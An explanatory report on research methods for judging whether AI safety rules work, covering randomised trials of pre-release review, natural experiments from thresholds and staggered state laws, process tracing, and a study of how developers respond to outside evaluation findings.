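### What feedback does to professional practice

The largest body of randomised evidence on checking professionals' work concerns "audit and feedback" in health care, in which someone measures how often doctors or nurses follow good practice and shows them the results. This usually carries no penalty, and is closer to an internal review of engineers' work than to an outside audit of a company.

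Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, the 2026 edition of a systematic review, covers 292 trials found in searches up to June 2020. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback on yes-or-no measures, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed gains of at least 8.6 points. The average gain was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2) when trials with larger effective samples were given more weight. If AI engineers responded the same way, a company where they complete 60% of required safety tests could expect feedback to raise that figure to between 63% and 66%.

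Feedback had larger effects when initial performance was poor. It also tended to work better when it covered the individual's own work, compared that work with the best performers', came from a respected colleague and included a plan for improvement. Comparison with the average performer made no clear difference, and repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. Most of these patterns come from comparing different trials, and the reviewers could not randomise which trials used which kind of feedback. Researchers may, for example, have used repeated feedback on the habits that were hardest to change. A company choosing between two kinds of feedback would learn more by assigning them to its own teams at random.

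The trials measured what professionals did, such as which drugs they prescribed, rather than whether patients became healthier. The reviewers judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as moderately certain.

### A trial that an AI company could run

In 2020 the economist Bo Cowgill and colleagues published an experiment in which about 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, and reminders or advice about bias, and found that biased data caused most of the biased predictions. The experiment shows that researchers can randomise engineers' working conditions, but these engineers were doing a set task without the pressure of a product launch or a manager's deadline.

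A trial inside a company could test whether products become safer when an engineer from another team has to approve each new AI feature before release. The company might have 60 product teams, each starting about ten features a year.

The researchers randomise by team, counting teams that share a manager or much of their code as one. For three months before the trial, outside testers measure how often each team releases serious flaws. The researchers pair teams with similar products and flaw rates, then toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the new review. The other team keeps the existing process.

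The main outcome is the share of released features that have a serious flaw. Outside testers, who don't know which teams have the review, spend four hours on each feature. Testing 600 features would take 2,400 hours, or less than a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

The denominator should include every feature the teams start, not only those they release. Otherwise, a review that delayed the most dangerous features past the end of the trial would change which features the testers saw. Unreleased features count as having released no flaw, so a review that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The researchers should therefore also report delays and the number of features released.

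The trial takes 18 months: three months of baseline testing, a year of enrolling new features, and three months for the last ones to come out. If the review works, the other teams get it afterwards.

With ten features per team and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 600 features give about as much information as 316 independent ones. If the review cuts the share of features released with a serious flaw from 40% to 25%, the trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would probably miss a much smaller effect, and serious injuries would be far too rare to compare. The researchers subtract one team's flaw rate from the other's within each pair and average the 30 differences. To see how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, they repeat the calculation many times, randomly swapping which team in each pair counts as having had the review.

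In the main analysis, called intention-to-treat analysis, every team stays in its assigned group even if it skips the review. This matters because teams that skip the review may differ in other ways from teams that complete it. At the Dutch hospital, patients' odds of death were 77% lower than before the checklist was introduced if staff completed it, and 57% higher if staff didn't use it at all. Skipping a checklist is unlikely to cause an increase that large. Staff probably skipped it more often in emergencies, when patients were already in danger. AI teams might likewise skip a review when a launch is rushed, and rushed launches may have more flaws anyway.

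A public agency could run the same trial with offices that buy AI systems rather than with product teams. The outside engineer would review each system before the office started using it.

### Objections to randomising rules

Teams talk to one another, so those without the rule may copy it. For this reason, Haynes and colleagues decided against assigning the checklist to individual operating rooms. In the company trial, if a third of the comparison teams adopted an equally good review of their own, the comparison group's flaw rate would fall from 40% to 35%, and a true effect of 15 points would look like 10. Assigning the rule to whole divisions reduces copying but leaves fewer units to compare. Researchers can also record which comparison teams start their own reviews, since copying usually makes an effective rule look weaker than it is.

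People may also behave differently because they know they are in a study. Measuring both groups in the same way largely cancels this effect, which a before-and-after study cannot do. It does not cancel the effect of people's excitement about trying something new, so researchers should check whether the benefit fades. In Norway, researchers took outcomes from routine hospital records and didn't tell clinicians which ones they would analyse. If a rule works only because someone is monitoring compliance, the monitoring is part of the rule, and a company that stops monitoring after the trial should expect to lose the benefit.

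Firms may refuse to take part in a trial because they fear bad publicity or a delay to their products. Those that agree may be unusually careful, and the results would then apply to firms like them but not to the rest. Regulators have more options than outside researchers. California did not need employers' consent to choose whom to inspect, and in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers working with the regulator randomised how factories hired and paid their pollution auditors. A legislature could write a lottery or a staggered start into an AI law. Randomising is easiest to defend when a regulator can inspect only some of the covered firms, say 100 of 500, because the other 400 would go without an inspection under any method of selection.

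Results from one setting may not hold in another. Levine warned that his study covered only one regulator, one kind of inspection and single-site firms in hazardous industries. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies that used audit and feedback to discourage treatments of little value. Audit and feedback cut the odds of such treatment by 18% on average, but the plausible range for a new setting ran from a 52% reduction to a 40% increase.

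AI models may change before an 18-month trial ends, so a finding that reviewers catch a certain kind of flaw could soon be out of date. A finding that teams ignore reviewers who can't block a release would probably last longer. Trials should therefore record what reviewers found and how teams responded, as well as the final flaw rate. Running the same trial at several companies would also show how much the effect varies between them, which even a large trial at one company can't show.

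## Natural experiments from deadlines, thresholds and borders

Few laws assign duties to firms at random, but most treat similar firms differently. A duty may begin on a particular date, apply only to firms above a certain size, or stop at a state border. When such a difference has little to do with how safe the firms would have been without the duty, researchers can use it as a natural experiment, in place of random assignment. Because the groups are not randomized, each design relies on an assumption to rule out selection bias, and researchers need a way to check that assumption.

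### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a law takes effect for some firms and not others. Regulated firms go from 10 to 7 incidents per 100 systems, while unregulated firms go from 9 to 8. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (regulated after − regulated before) − (unregulated after − unregulated before)

= (7 − 10) − (8 − 9) = −2.

The fall of 1 among unregulated firms is an estimate of how much the rate would have fallen among regulated firms without the law. By that estimate, regulated firms would have gone from 10 incidents per 100 systems to 9. They went to 7, so the law prevented 2 incidents per 100 systems. Comparing regulated firms before and after the law would have given an effect of 3, and comparing the two groups after the law would have given only 1.

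The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the law. This assumption is called parallel trends. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) sets out a second assumption, that firms do not respond before the law starts. If regulated firms had already cut their incidents from 11 to 10 while preparing for the law, its true effect would be −3, and the estimate of −2 would be too small. Spillover can also make the estimate too small. If half of the fall among unregulated firms came from copying the regulated ones, the true effect would be −2.5.

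Researchers usually check for parallel trends by comparing the two groups over several earlier periods. Diverging trends are a warning, but *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out that they may come from anticipation of the law, from trends that were never parallel, or from both. Data from before the first public draft of the law help separate the two.

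Trends that are parallel in absolute numbers may not be parallel in percentages. In the example, incidents at unregulated firms fell by 11%. The same percentage fall would have taken regulated firms to 8.9, making the effect −1.9 instead of −2. The choice between numbers and percentages matters much more when one group starts with four times as many incidents as the other, so researchers should make it before they see the results.

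### When states adopt a rule at different times

States often pass similar laws in different years. The usual way to analyse them is a two-way fixed effects regression,

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ,

where Yᵢₜ is the outcome in state i and year t, αᵢ is the state's usual level, λₜ is a change common to all states that year, and Dᵢₜ is 1 if the law is in force. The remaining variation is εᵢₜ, and β is supposed to be the law's effect. But β can be badly wrong when the effect grows over time.

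Suppose two states would each have 10 incidents every year without a law. The law prevents one incident in its first year and four in its second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law from year 2) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| State B (law from year 3) | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Here the regression averages two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, A's incidents fall by 1 relative to B's, which gives −1. From year 2 to year 3, B adopts the law and its incidents fall by 1, but A's fall by 3, which gives (9 − 10) − (6 − 9) = +2. The average is +0.5, so the regression estimates that the law adds half an incident a year, even though it reduced incidents every time. The example has the same structure as one in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021).

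The problem comes from using A as the comparison for B after A has adopted the law, which *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) calls a "forbidden comparison". Studies of AI laws could easily have this problem, because auditors and inspectors may take years to become good at their work. Newer methods compare each adopting state only with states that have no law yet, or use data from before adoption to predict what would have happened without one. In the example, they would correctly estimate an effect of −1 for A's first year, but they could not estimate an effect for year 3, when every state has the law.

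In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers and test how often this matters. Switching to a newer method reversed the sign of the estimate in 12.0% or 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the method. Many of these reversals were probably noise. Hull put the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at between 0.7% and 2.4%. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors 9% or 40% larger on average. Reporting both kinds of estimate therefore makes sense, although neither corrects for trends that were not parallel.

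Staggered starts also happen by accident inside companies. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Headquarters halved the target in July 2025, but some branches took the memo announcing the change as only a guideline. Nineteen branches switched immediately, others later, and 15 kept the old target for the rest of the year.

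The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee a month, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, and sales had followed similar trends before the switch. In the query logs, employees' totals clustered at 200 until their branch switched and then at 100, which confirmed that the branches were applying different rules. A company that introduces an AI safety review to its teams at different times could run the same analysis if it records when each team started.

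### State laws on AI in election campaigns

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require a label on it. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) examined whether these laws affected the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. They collected text and images from the campaign websites, X accounts and emails they could find.

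Pangram, a commercial detector, scored each piece of text from 0 (no AI assistance) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini classified images as AI-generated or not. On 340 images that earlier researchers had labelled, GPT-5.4-mini's classification matched the label 78.3% of the time, and most of its errors were AI images it missed. Overall, the tools detected AI in 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images.

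The researchers then scored each campaign on how much AI content it had. They used a two-way fixed effects regression to compare candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, relative to candidates elsewhere in the same year. This comparison relies on the fourteen states that changed status during the study.

| Office | Candidates | Difference in AI score under a law | 95% confidence interval |
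|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |

Only the federal difference is statistically significant. It is large compared with typical use, since the average US House campaign scored about 0.06 in 2024. But the estimate for state candidates is nearly as large, and its interval includes the federal figure, so the results are weak evidence that federal and state candidates respond differently. There were too few municipal candidates to learn much.

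The federal result also rests on limited evidence. Of the 956 federal candidates the researchers counted, 938 ran in 2024, most of them in the general election. Each state's law was either in force on that day or not, so the researchers needed special elections to compare federal candidates in the same state before and after a law took effect. There were only a few such elections. When so few states provide before-and-after comparisons, confidence intervals can be much too narrow.

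Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that the differences are descriptive and do not show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. They describe no correction for states adopting laws at different times, although the many states without a law provide some clean comparisons. They also dropped about 45% of candidates because they found no content from them to score. If a law led some campaigns to post less, the remaining candidates would no longer be comparable.

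A different model in the same paper, which relied more on differences between states, gave results in the opposite direction. In this model, candidates subject to a disclosure law had scores 0.003 higher than those under no law, and candidates subject to a ban had scores 0.009 higher. This may be because states with more AI content in their campaigns were more likely to legislate.

Even a perfect comparison would not have shown whether the laws work, because the study counted all detectable AI content, while most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, such as a fabricated video of an opponent. A candidate who uses a chatbot to tidy up her page on school funding raises her score in the study without doing anything those laws restrict. If 6% of campaign material were AI-generated and one in 50 of those items were deceptive, a law that removed half of the deceptive items would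 lower the AI-generated share from 6% to 5.94%, a change far too small for this study to detect.

Twenty-four of the 26 states require a label, so a campaign could comply and still use as much AI as before. Many of the laws apply only in the last few months before an election, but the website text has no dates. The study also leaves out video, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss deceptive uses as a result. The laws cover the general public as well as candidates, so a supporter could break the law by posting a fake video without affecting the candidate's score.

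The researchers chose the broad measure because a law might make campaigns warier of AI in general. That is reasonable to study, but a fall in harmless uses would be a side effect, and arguably a bad one. To test whether the laws achieve their main purpose, researchers could sample campaign images, audio and video from the period each law covers. People who don't know which state an item came from would judge whether it is deceptive, and the researchers would then measure the share of items that are both deceptive and unlabelled.

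### What a size threshold can reveal

If a law applies only to firms above a certain size, those just above the line should be much like those just below it. Regression discontinuity compares the two. If X is a firm's size and c is the threshold, then

effect at c = lim(x↓c) E(Y | X = x) − lim(x↑c) E(Y | X = x).

The terms are the average outcomes as size approaches the threshold from above and from below. In practice, researchers fit a line or curve on each side and measure the gap between the two at the threshold. This assumes that, without the law, the average outcome would change smoothly with size at the threshold, and that no other law starts there.

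One such comparison uses the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check a company's internal controls over its financial reporting, such as rules on who can approve a payment. This requirement has generally applied to companies whose public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) is at least $75 million.

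Jenny McCallen and three colleagues describe their study of this threshold on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The study covered companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Some companies' legal status did not match their current float, so the researchers treated the threshold as an encouragement to comply, much as a trial might offer companies a free audit. Companies that complied paid 50% more in audit fees and had 25% higher selling and administrative expenses. The researchers found no improvement in the reliability of these companies' accounts, measured by later corrections and unusual accounting adjustments.

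An earlier study, *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010), found that the section led companies to report their earnings more conservatively, but that compliance also reduced the market value of small firms. Corrections are also an ambiguous measure, because a better audit may uncover old errors and so increase the number of corrections at first. Both studies mainly concern small companies, and an audit that does little for a company worth $75 million might still prevent fraud at one worth $50 billion.

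### How firms stay below the line

Regression discontinuity fails if firms can choose which side of the threshold they are on. Suppose a law applies only to firms above a certain size, and the 100 firms just below that threshold and the 100 just above it both average 5 incidents per firm. Twenty careless firms above the threshold, with 9 incidents each, shrink slightly to avoid the law. The average below the threshold rises to 5.7 and the average above it falls to 4.0, so the law appears to prevent 1.7 incidents per firm when it has prevented none.

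Counting firms on each side of the threshold is a good check for avoidance, which leaves too many just below it. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, did this with the public floats companies reported from 1993 to 2015. He found no bunching before Sarbanes-Oxley. From 2003, he found 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 expected, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010.

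*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) examined how companies stayed small. Compared with slightly larger companies, exempt ones invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. The regulator measured float on one day a year, at the end of a company's second financial quarter. In that quarter, exempt companies also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, which would push down their share price just before the measurement.

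A study of audit quality would miss some of this harm, because a factory cancelled to avoid an audit isn't counted as a compliance cost. Bunching can help to estimate the burden. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, used it to estimate that three disclosure and governance rules each cost 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. Dharmapala is more cautious. He found modest bunching, which casts some doubt on claims of a very heavy burden but could also mean that companies find it expensive to keep their float down.

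Researchers can reduce the bias by classifying firms according to the size they were before they had a reason to change it. Iliev used companies' 2002 floats to predict which side of the threshold they would be on in 2004. Legislators can also help by choosing a size measure that companies can't easily adjust. In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to require the control audit only from companies with a float of at least $2 billion. The proposal, *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), would average the share price over ten trading days and require a company to exceed the threshold two years in a row before the audit applied. If the SEC adopts it, many companies will become exempt at once, and researchers could compare them with somewhat larger companies that still need the audit.

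### When a law covers everyone, or only one state

If a law covers every firm on the same day, researchers may have only the history of the outcome to go on. An interrupted time series extends the earlier trend and measures how far the outcome departs from it:

Yₜ = a + bt + cPₜ + d(t − T)Pₜ + eₜ.

T is the law's start date, and Pₜ is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. b is the slope of the earlier trend, c is the law's immediate effect, d is its effect on the slope, and eₜ is random variation. Suppose a chatbot's rate of unsafe responses has been falling by 0.2 percentage points a month and stands at 8% just before a law starts. If the trend continued, the rate would be 7.8% in the first month under the law. If the rate is instead 6.5%, the immediate effect is −1.3 percentage points.

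This assumes that the old trend would have continued, which is a strong assumption for AI products because a developer may release a new model every few months, and each release can change the rate suddenly. To check, researchers can look for a similar change in an outcome the law doesn't cover, or repeat the analysis with false start dates. If many false dates also produce effects of −1.3, the result for the real date is little evidence that the law worked.

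Where one state has acted and others have not, a synthetic control builds a substitute for it out of several others. Researchers choose a weight wⱼ for each comparison state, with no negative weights and a total of 1, so that the weighted average tracks the real state before the law. Afterwards,

effect = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ,

where Y₁ₜ is the outcome in the state with the law. Suppose California had 8 and then 7 incidents per 100 systems before its law, Texas had 10 and 9, and Washington had 6 and 5. An equal mix of Texas and Washington matches California exactly. If Texas then has 8, Washington 5 and California 5, the mix predicts 6.5, and the estimated effect is −1.5.

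A mix of other states could easily match California for two years by luck, so researchers need a much longer record. They also have to assume that the mix would have kept tracking California without the law and that the law did not affect the other states. As a check, they repeat the calculation for each comparison state as if it had passed the law. If several of those states show gaps as large as California's, California's gap is probably noise. With nine comparison states, California has a 1 in 10 chance of showing the largest gap by luck, so this check can't provide strong evidence without more states.

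### Comparisons available in AI law

By late 2026, AI laws contained several such thresholds and dates, but each had at least one serious weakness as a natural experiment.

| Source of comparison | Anticipation | Spillover | Bunching | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold in state frontier laws | Developers wrote safety frameworks before the laws | Smaller developers can copy larger ones | Developers can train just below the line | A handful of companies |
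| Revenue threshold in the same laws | A growing company can see the line coming | As above | Possible, but costly for a growing company | Very few near the line |
| Borders between states | Start dates known well in advance | Severe, since one model serves every state | A developer could withhold a model from one state | The same companies in each state |
| Start dates for the EU's high-risk duties | Severe, since firms prepared for an earlier date | Vendors may sell one version worldwide | Vendors can describe systems as lower-risk | Many vendors and users |

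California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their laws place the main duties on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so comparing frontier developers just above and just below $500 million would measure only the effect of the larger developers' additional duties.

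The definitions need checking before anyone sorts companies into groups, because published summaries of the same law can disagree. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes New York's law as also requiring more than $100 million in computing costs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says a $100 million threshold appeared in an earlier version and that amendments replaced it with the revenue test.

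There are too few companies to use regression discontinuity at either threshold. New York's law covers a handful, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, whereas Dharmapala had more than a thousand observations just below the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold. Outsiders also often don't know how much computing power a developer used, so they couldn't tell which models were near the computing threshold.

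A developer could stay below the computing threshold by stopping a training run early or by finding a more efficient method. A more efficient method might let it avoid the law with a model just as dangerous as its rivals'. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois counts later modifications to a model as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

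Comparing states is of little use for evaluating frontier AI laws. New York's law applies to models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, and California's is not explicitly limited to companies based there. The laws are also nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that one company has already published a voluntary framework designed to satisfy both laws and Illinois's. If people in Texas use the same model under the same safeguards, a difference-in-differences comparison of California and Texas would show no effect even if California's law had made the model much safer.

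Illinois adds an external audit requirement, but it covers the same large developers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the state's audit and safety framework requirements start on 1 January 2028, a year after most of its other duties. Developers therefore have plenty of time to prepare, and an evaluator who starts collecting data in 2027 may find that much of the change has already happened.

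One possible comparison group is models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act's stricter rules for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵, so these models come under the EU's rules but not the three states'. Comparing them over time with larger models would hold the EU's rules roughly constant. But the larger models are likely to gain dangerous abilities sooner, and a company may use the same safety team for both kinds.

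Laws on how people use AI offer better comparisons than laws on how companies build it. A candidate for a state legislature runs in one state, and an employer hires for jobs in particular places, so a local rule can change what they do without changing the underlying model. There are also thousands of candidates and employers to compare.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI share some of these advantages. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI built into products such as medical devices. For the eight months between those dates, only the first group will be under the rules.

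Using that gap as a natural experiment is difficult because hiring software and medical devices have little reason to follow parallel trends. Anticipation is a bigger problem. The amendment took effect only six days before the duties for hiring systems had been due to start, so some vendors had already done much of the work. Others may have waited because they expected a delay, or may now hope for another. Gao and colleagues note that the first Sarbanes-Oxley postponement for small companies similarly raised expectations of further extensions and a possible exemption. Comparing vendors that prepared early with those that waited would bring back selection bias, because the early ones were probably more careful.

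A more promising study would follow multinational employers that use the same hiring software inside and outside the EU. The Act places duties, including human oversight, on organisations that use a high-risk system as well as on its vendor. An employer could therefore change how its recruiters in Paris handle the software's recommendations while its recruiters in London continue as before. Researchers would compare the change in wrongly rejected applicants at each office, using the same test of applicants' qualifications throughout. The comparison would miss any effect that also reaches London, whether because the vendor improves the software for everyone or because the London office copies the Paris procedures.

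The postponement gives researchers 16 extra months to collect data before the rules apply to hiring. They should also ask each employer when it began to prepare and which preparations it stopped after the delay. If an employer trained its recruiters in early 2026, researchers can measure how it hired before that only if its older hiring records survive.

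## Causal evidence when there are only a few companies

Thousands of employers use hiring software, but very few companies build the most capable AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve. Suppose a lottery assigned a new review rule to six of the twelve. A test at the conventional 5% significance level would have an 80% chance of detecting the rule's effect only if the effect were about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the outcome across companies. If the outcome were the share of releases with a serious flaw, and its standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the rule would have to cut that share by about 18 points.

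A real comparison would be even harder, because the companies copy one another's methods and new laws tend to apply to all the large ones at once, as Illinois's audit requirement will in 2028.

Even one company makes many decisions, and most of them leave traces in messages, code and minutes. Researchers can use these traces to investigate what caused a single decision, much as a coroner investigates a single death.

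### Weighing clues with process tracing

Process tracing, as BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* defines it, uses clues from within a case to decide between rival explanations. Suppose a developer fixes a flaw in a model soon after outside testers report it. Let H be the claim that the report caused the fix, meaning that the developer would not otherwise have made it before release, and let E be a clue. By Bayes' rule,

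odds of H after the clue = odds of H before the clue × P(E | H)/P(E | not H).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the clue is if H is true than if it is false. Say a researcher starts with a probability of 0.3 that the report caused the fix. She then learns that within a week of receiving the report, the developer changed exactly the component it named. She thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if the report caused the fix and a 10% chance if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds rise from 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 to 2.57, and the probability rises to 2.57/3.57, or about 0.72.

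TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for evaluators, credits the political scientist Stephen Van Evera with distinguishing four kinds of test in 1997. The tests differ in how likely the clue is under each explanation. The table gives an invented example of each test, starting from a probability of 30%.

| Test | Clue | P(E given H) | P(E given not H) | Probability of H if the clue is there | If it is missing |
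|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | The developer recently praised the testers in public | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | The report arrived before the developer approved the fix | 0.98 | 0.5 | 46% | 2% |
| Smoking-gun | The engineer's request for the change names the report as the reason | 0.3 | 0.02 | 87% | 23% |
| Doubly decisive | A complete decision log shows a plan to release without the fix, then a reversal that cites the report | 0.95 | 0.01 | 98% | 2% |

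An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but many wrong explanations pass. If the developer approved the fix in March and the report came in April, the report did not cause the fix. If the report came first, the developer may still have been about to fix the flaw anyway. A smoking-gun test works the other way round. If an engineer names the report as the reason for the fix, that is strong evidence that the report caused it, but many engineers never write down their reasons, so the lack of such a note is only weak evidence against it. According to BetterEvaluation, evaluations rarely have evidence that would strongly support an explanation if found and rule it out if missing.

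The names describe how a clue works in a particular case, so a clue that is a strong test at one company can be a weak one at another. For example, if a company often backdates its approvals, the order of the dates is only a straw-in-the-wind test.

The hardest number to estimate is usually P(E | not H), because developers change their plans for many reasons. Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a model called Astra 6.1 after its own testing showed that it fell short of safety standards. Two months later, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic announced a six-week delay to strengthen a new model's safeguards against unauthorised hacking. When companies postpone or cancel models on their own initiative,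 a change to a release after an outside test is weak evidence that the test caused it.

Researchers can also go wrong by counting the same clue twice. A second, independent clue with a ratio of 6 would raise the probability from 0.72 to 0.94. But if the second clue is an email that repeats meeting minutes they have already counted, the probability should stay at 0.72. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the first clue alone, a researcher who started at 0.1 would end at 0.40, and one who started at 0.5 would end at 0.86. If researchers publish the starting probability and each ratio, readers who disagree with one of them can redo the calculation.

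Two rival explanations may both be partly right. A 2019 addendum to Collier (2011), a standard introduction to process tracing, mentions later work by Sherry Zaks on rival explanations that do not exclude each other. For example, an outside report and an internal test could each have been enough to prompt a fix, so the company would have made it even if only one of them had existed. Or the internal test might have revealed the problem, and the outside report might have persuaded managers to pay for the repair.

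### Contribution analysis and realist evaluation

Contribution analysis is a method for cases where several causes work together. John Mayne developed it at Canada's Office of the Auditor General around 2000, for programmes that had no comparison group. Evaluators write down the programme theory and other possible causes of the result, then collect evidence on each link in the theory. They draft an account of what happened, ask where a sceptic would attack it, and gather more evidence on those points before revising it.

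Suppose a developer adds a filter for dangerous chemistry questions in the same quarter as an outside report, a failed internal test and a scandal at a rival company. The evaluators might learn that the developer funded the work because of the scandal, scheduled it because of the failed test, and trained the filter on attacks from the outside report. They would conclude that the report contributed by improving the filter, although the developer would have built one anyway. A process tracer who asked only whether the report caused the filter would have answered no and missed that contribution.

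A finding that the report "contributed" can describe anything from a decisive influence to a minor one, and the method doesn't estimate how much worse the filter would have been without the report. A chain of plausible links may also satisfy an evaluator who wants the programme to look good, especially if the programme is paying her. She can guard against this by writing down beforehand what evidence would lead her to conclude that the report contributed nothing.

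Realist evaluation, which Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out in 1997, asks what it is about a programme that works, for whom and in what circumstances. Its basic unit is a combination of context, mechanism and outcome. An outside report could change a release by telling engineers something they didn't know, by threatening the company with bad publicity, or by strengthening the hand of safety staff who already wanted a delay. These mechanisms lead to different predictions:

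- If reports work by informing engineers, they will have little effect on flaws the company already knows about.
- If they work through publicity, confidential reports will get fewer responses than published ones.
- If they strengthen the safety staff, they will do most where those staff exist and have lost an argument.

The answer would help a regulator decide whether to spend money on better testers, compulsory publication or the authority of safety teams. But three mechanisms and three yes-or-no features of the context, such as whether the launch date is fixed, already make 24 combinations, twice the number of companies. An evaluator can also explain any disappointing result by adding another feature. TASO advises that the more researchers alter a hypothesis to fit awkward evidence, the more important it is to derive new predictions from it and test them.

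### What companies said about 179 outside findings

Researchers can also apply one simple rule to many cases. Stephen Casper and three colleagues did this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard's Belfer Center, November 2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

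Only a minority of these were warnings that a particular company could act on. The researchers classed 211 as adverse empirical findings, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described something that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of frontier developers' own published frameworks. The researchers had set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211 findings met them.

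They then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. The response had to be a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

Governments also rarely responded. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

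The 86% can include warnings that companies acted on, so it is not the share they ignored. Suppose an outside group shows that a model gives usable instructions for making a weapon, and a month later the developer retrains the model and announces "improved safety". Under the coding rule, the finding still lacks a response. A developer might be vague for a good reason, such as keeping attackers from learning how to get around the repair, or for a less admirable one, such as not wanting to advertise the flaw.

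A developer publicly crediting testers for a fix is what process tracing calls a "smoking gun", meaning that its presence is strong evidence that the testers' finding caused the fix, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. Suppose developers publicly credited testers for 40% of the fixes that a finding caused and 2% of other fixes. If the probability that a finding caused a particular fix started at 30%, the absence of a credit would lower it only to 21%.

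The same problem affects the total. The researchers found qualifying responses to 25 of the 179 findings, but nobody knows how often companies publicly credit an outside finding when they act on it. If they do so half the time, they acted on about 50 findings, or 28%. If they do so a fifth of the time, they acted on about 125, or 70%.

The 25 may also include fixes that would have happened anyway. Thanking an outside tester is easy and makes a company look responsible, even if its engineers had already scheduled the repair. If ten of the 25 were such fixes, the findings can be shown to have changed the company's behaviour in at most 15 cases, or 8%.

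The choice of reports matters too, because the study covers only published ones. Testers who work under an agreement with a developer often report flaws privately, and developers may respond more readily to these private reports. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the UK's AI Security Institute, some of which led to fixes. Developers also had at most three and a half months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared.

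The Belfer Center researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in an attributable and verifiable way. This matters because a legislator relying on public documents could not confirm that companies act on most of the dangers outsiders find. The researchers also compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal rules for access, response and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Their counts are consistent with that conclusion but can't show whether it is true, because they don't compare findings covered by such rules with similar findings that weren't.

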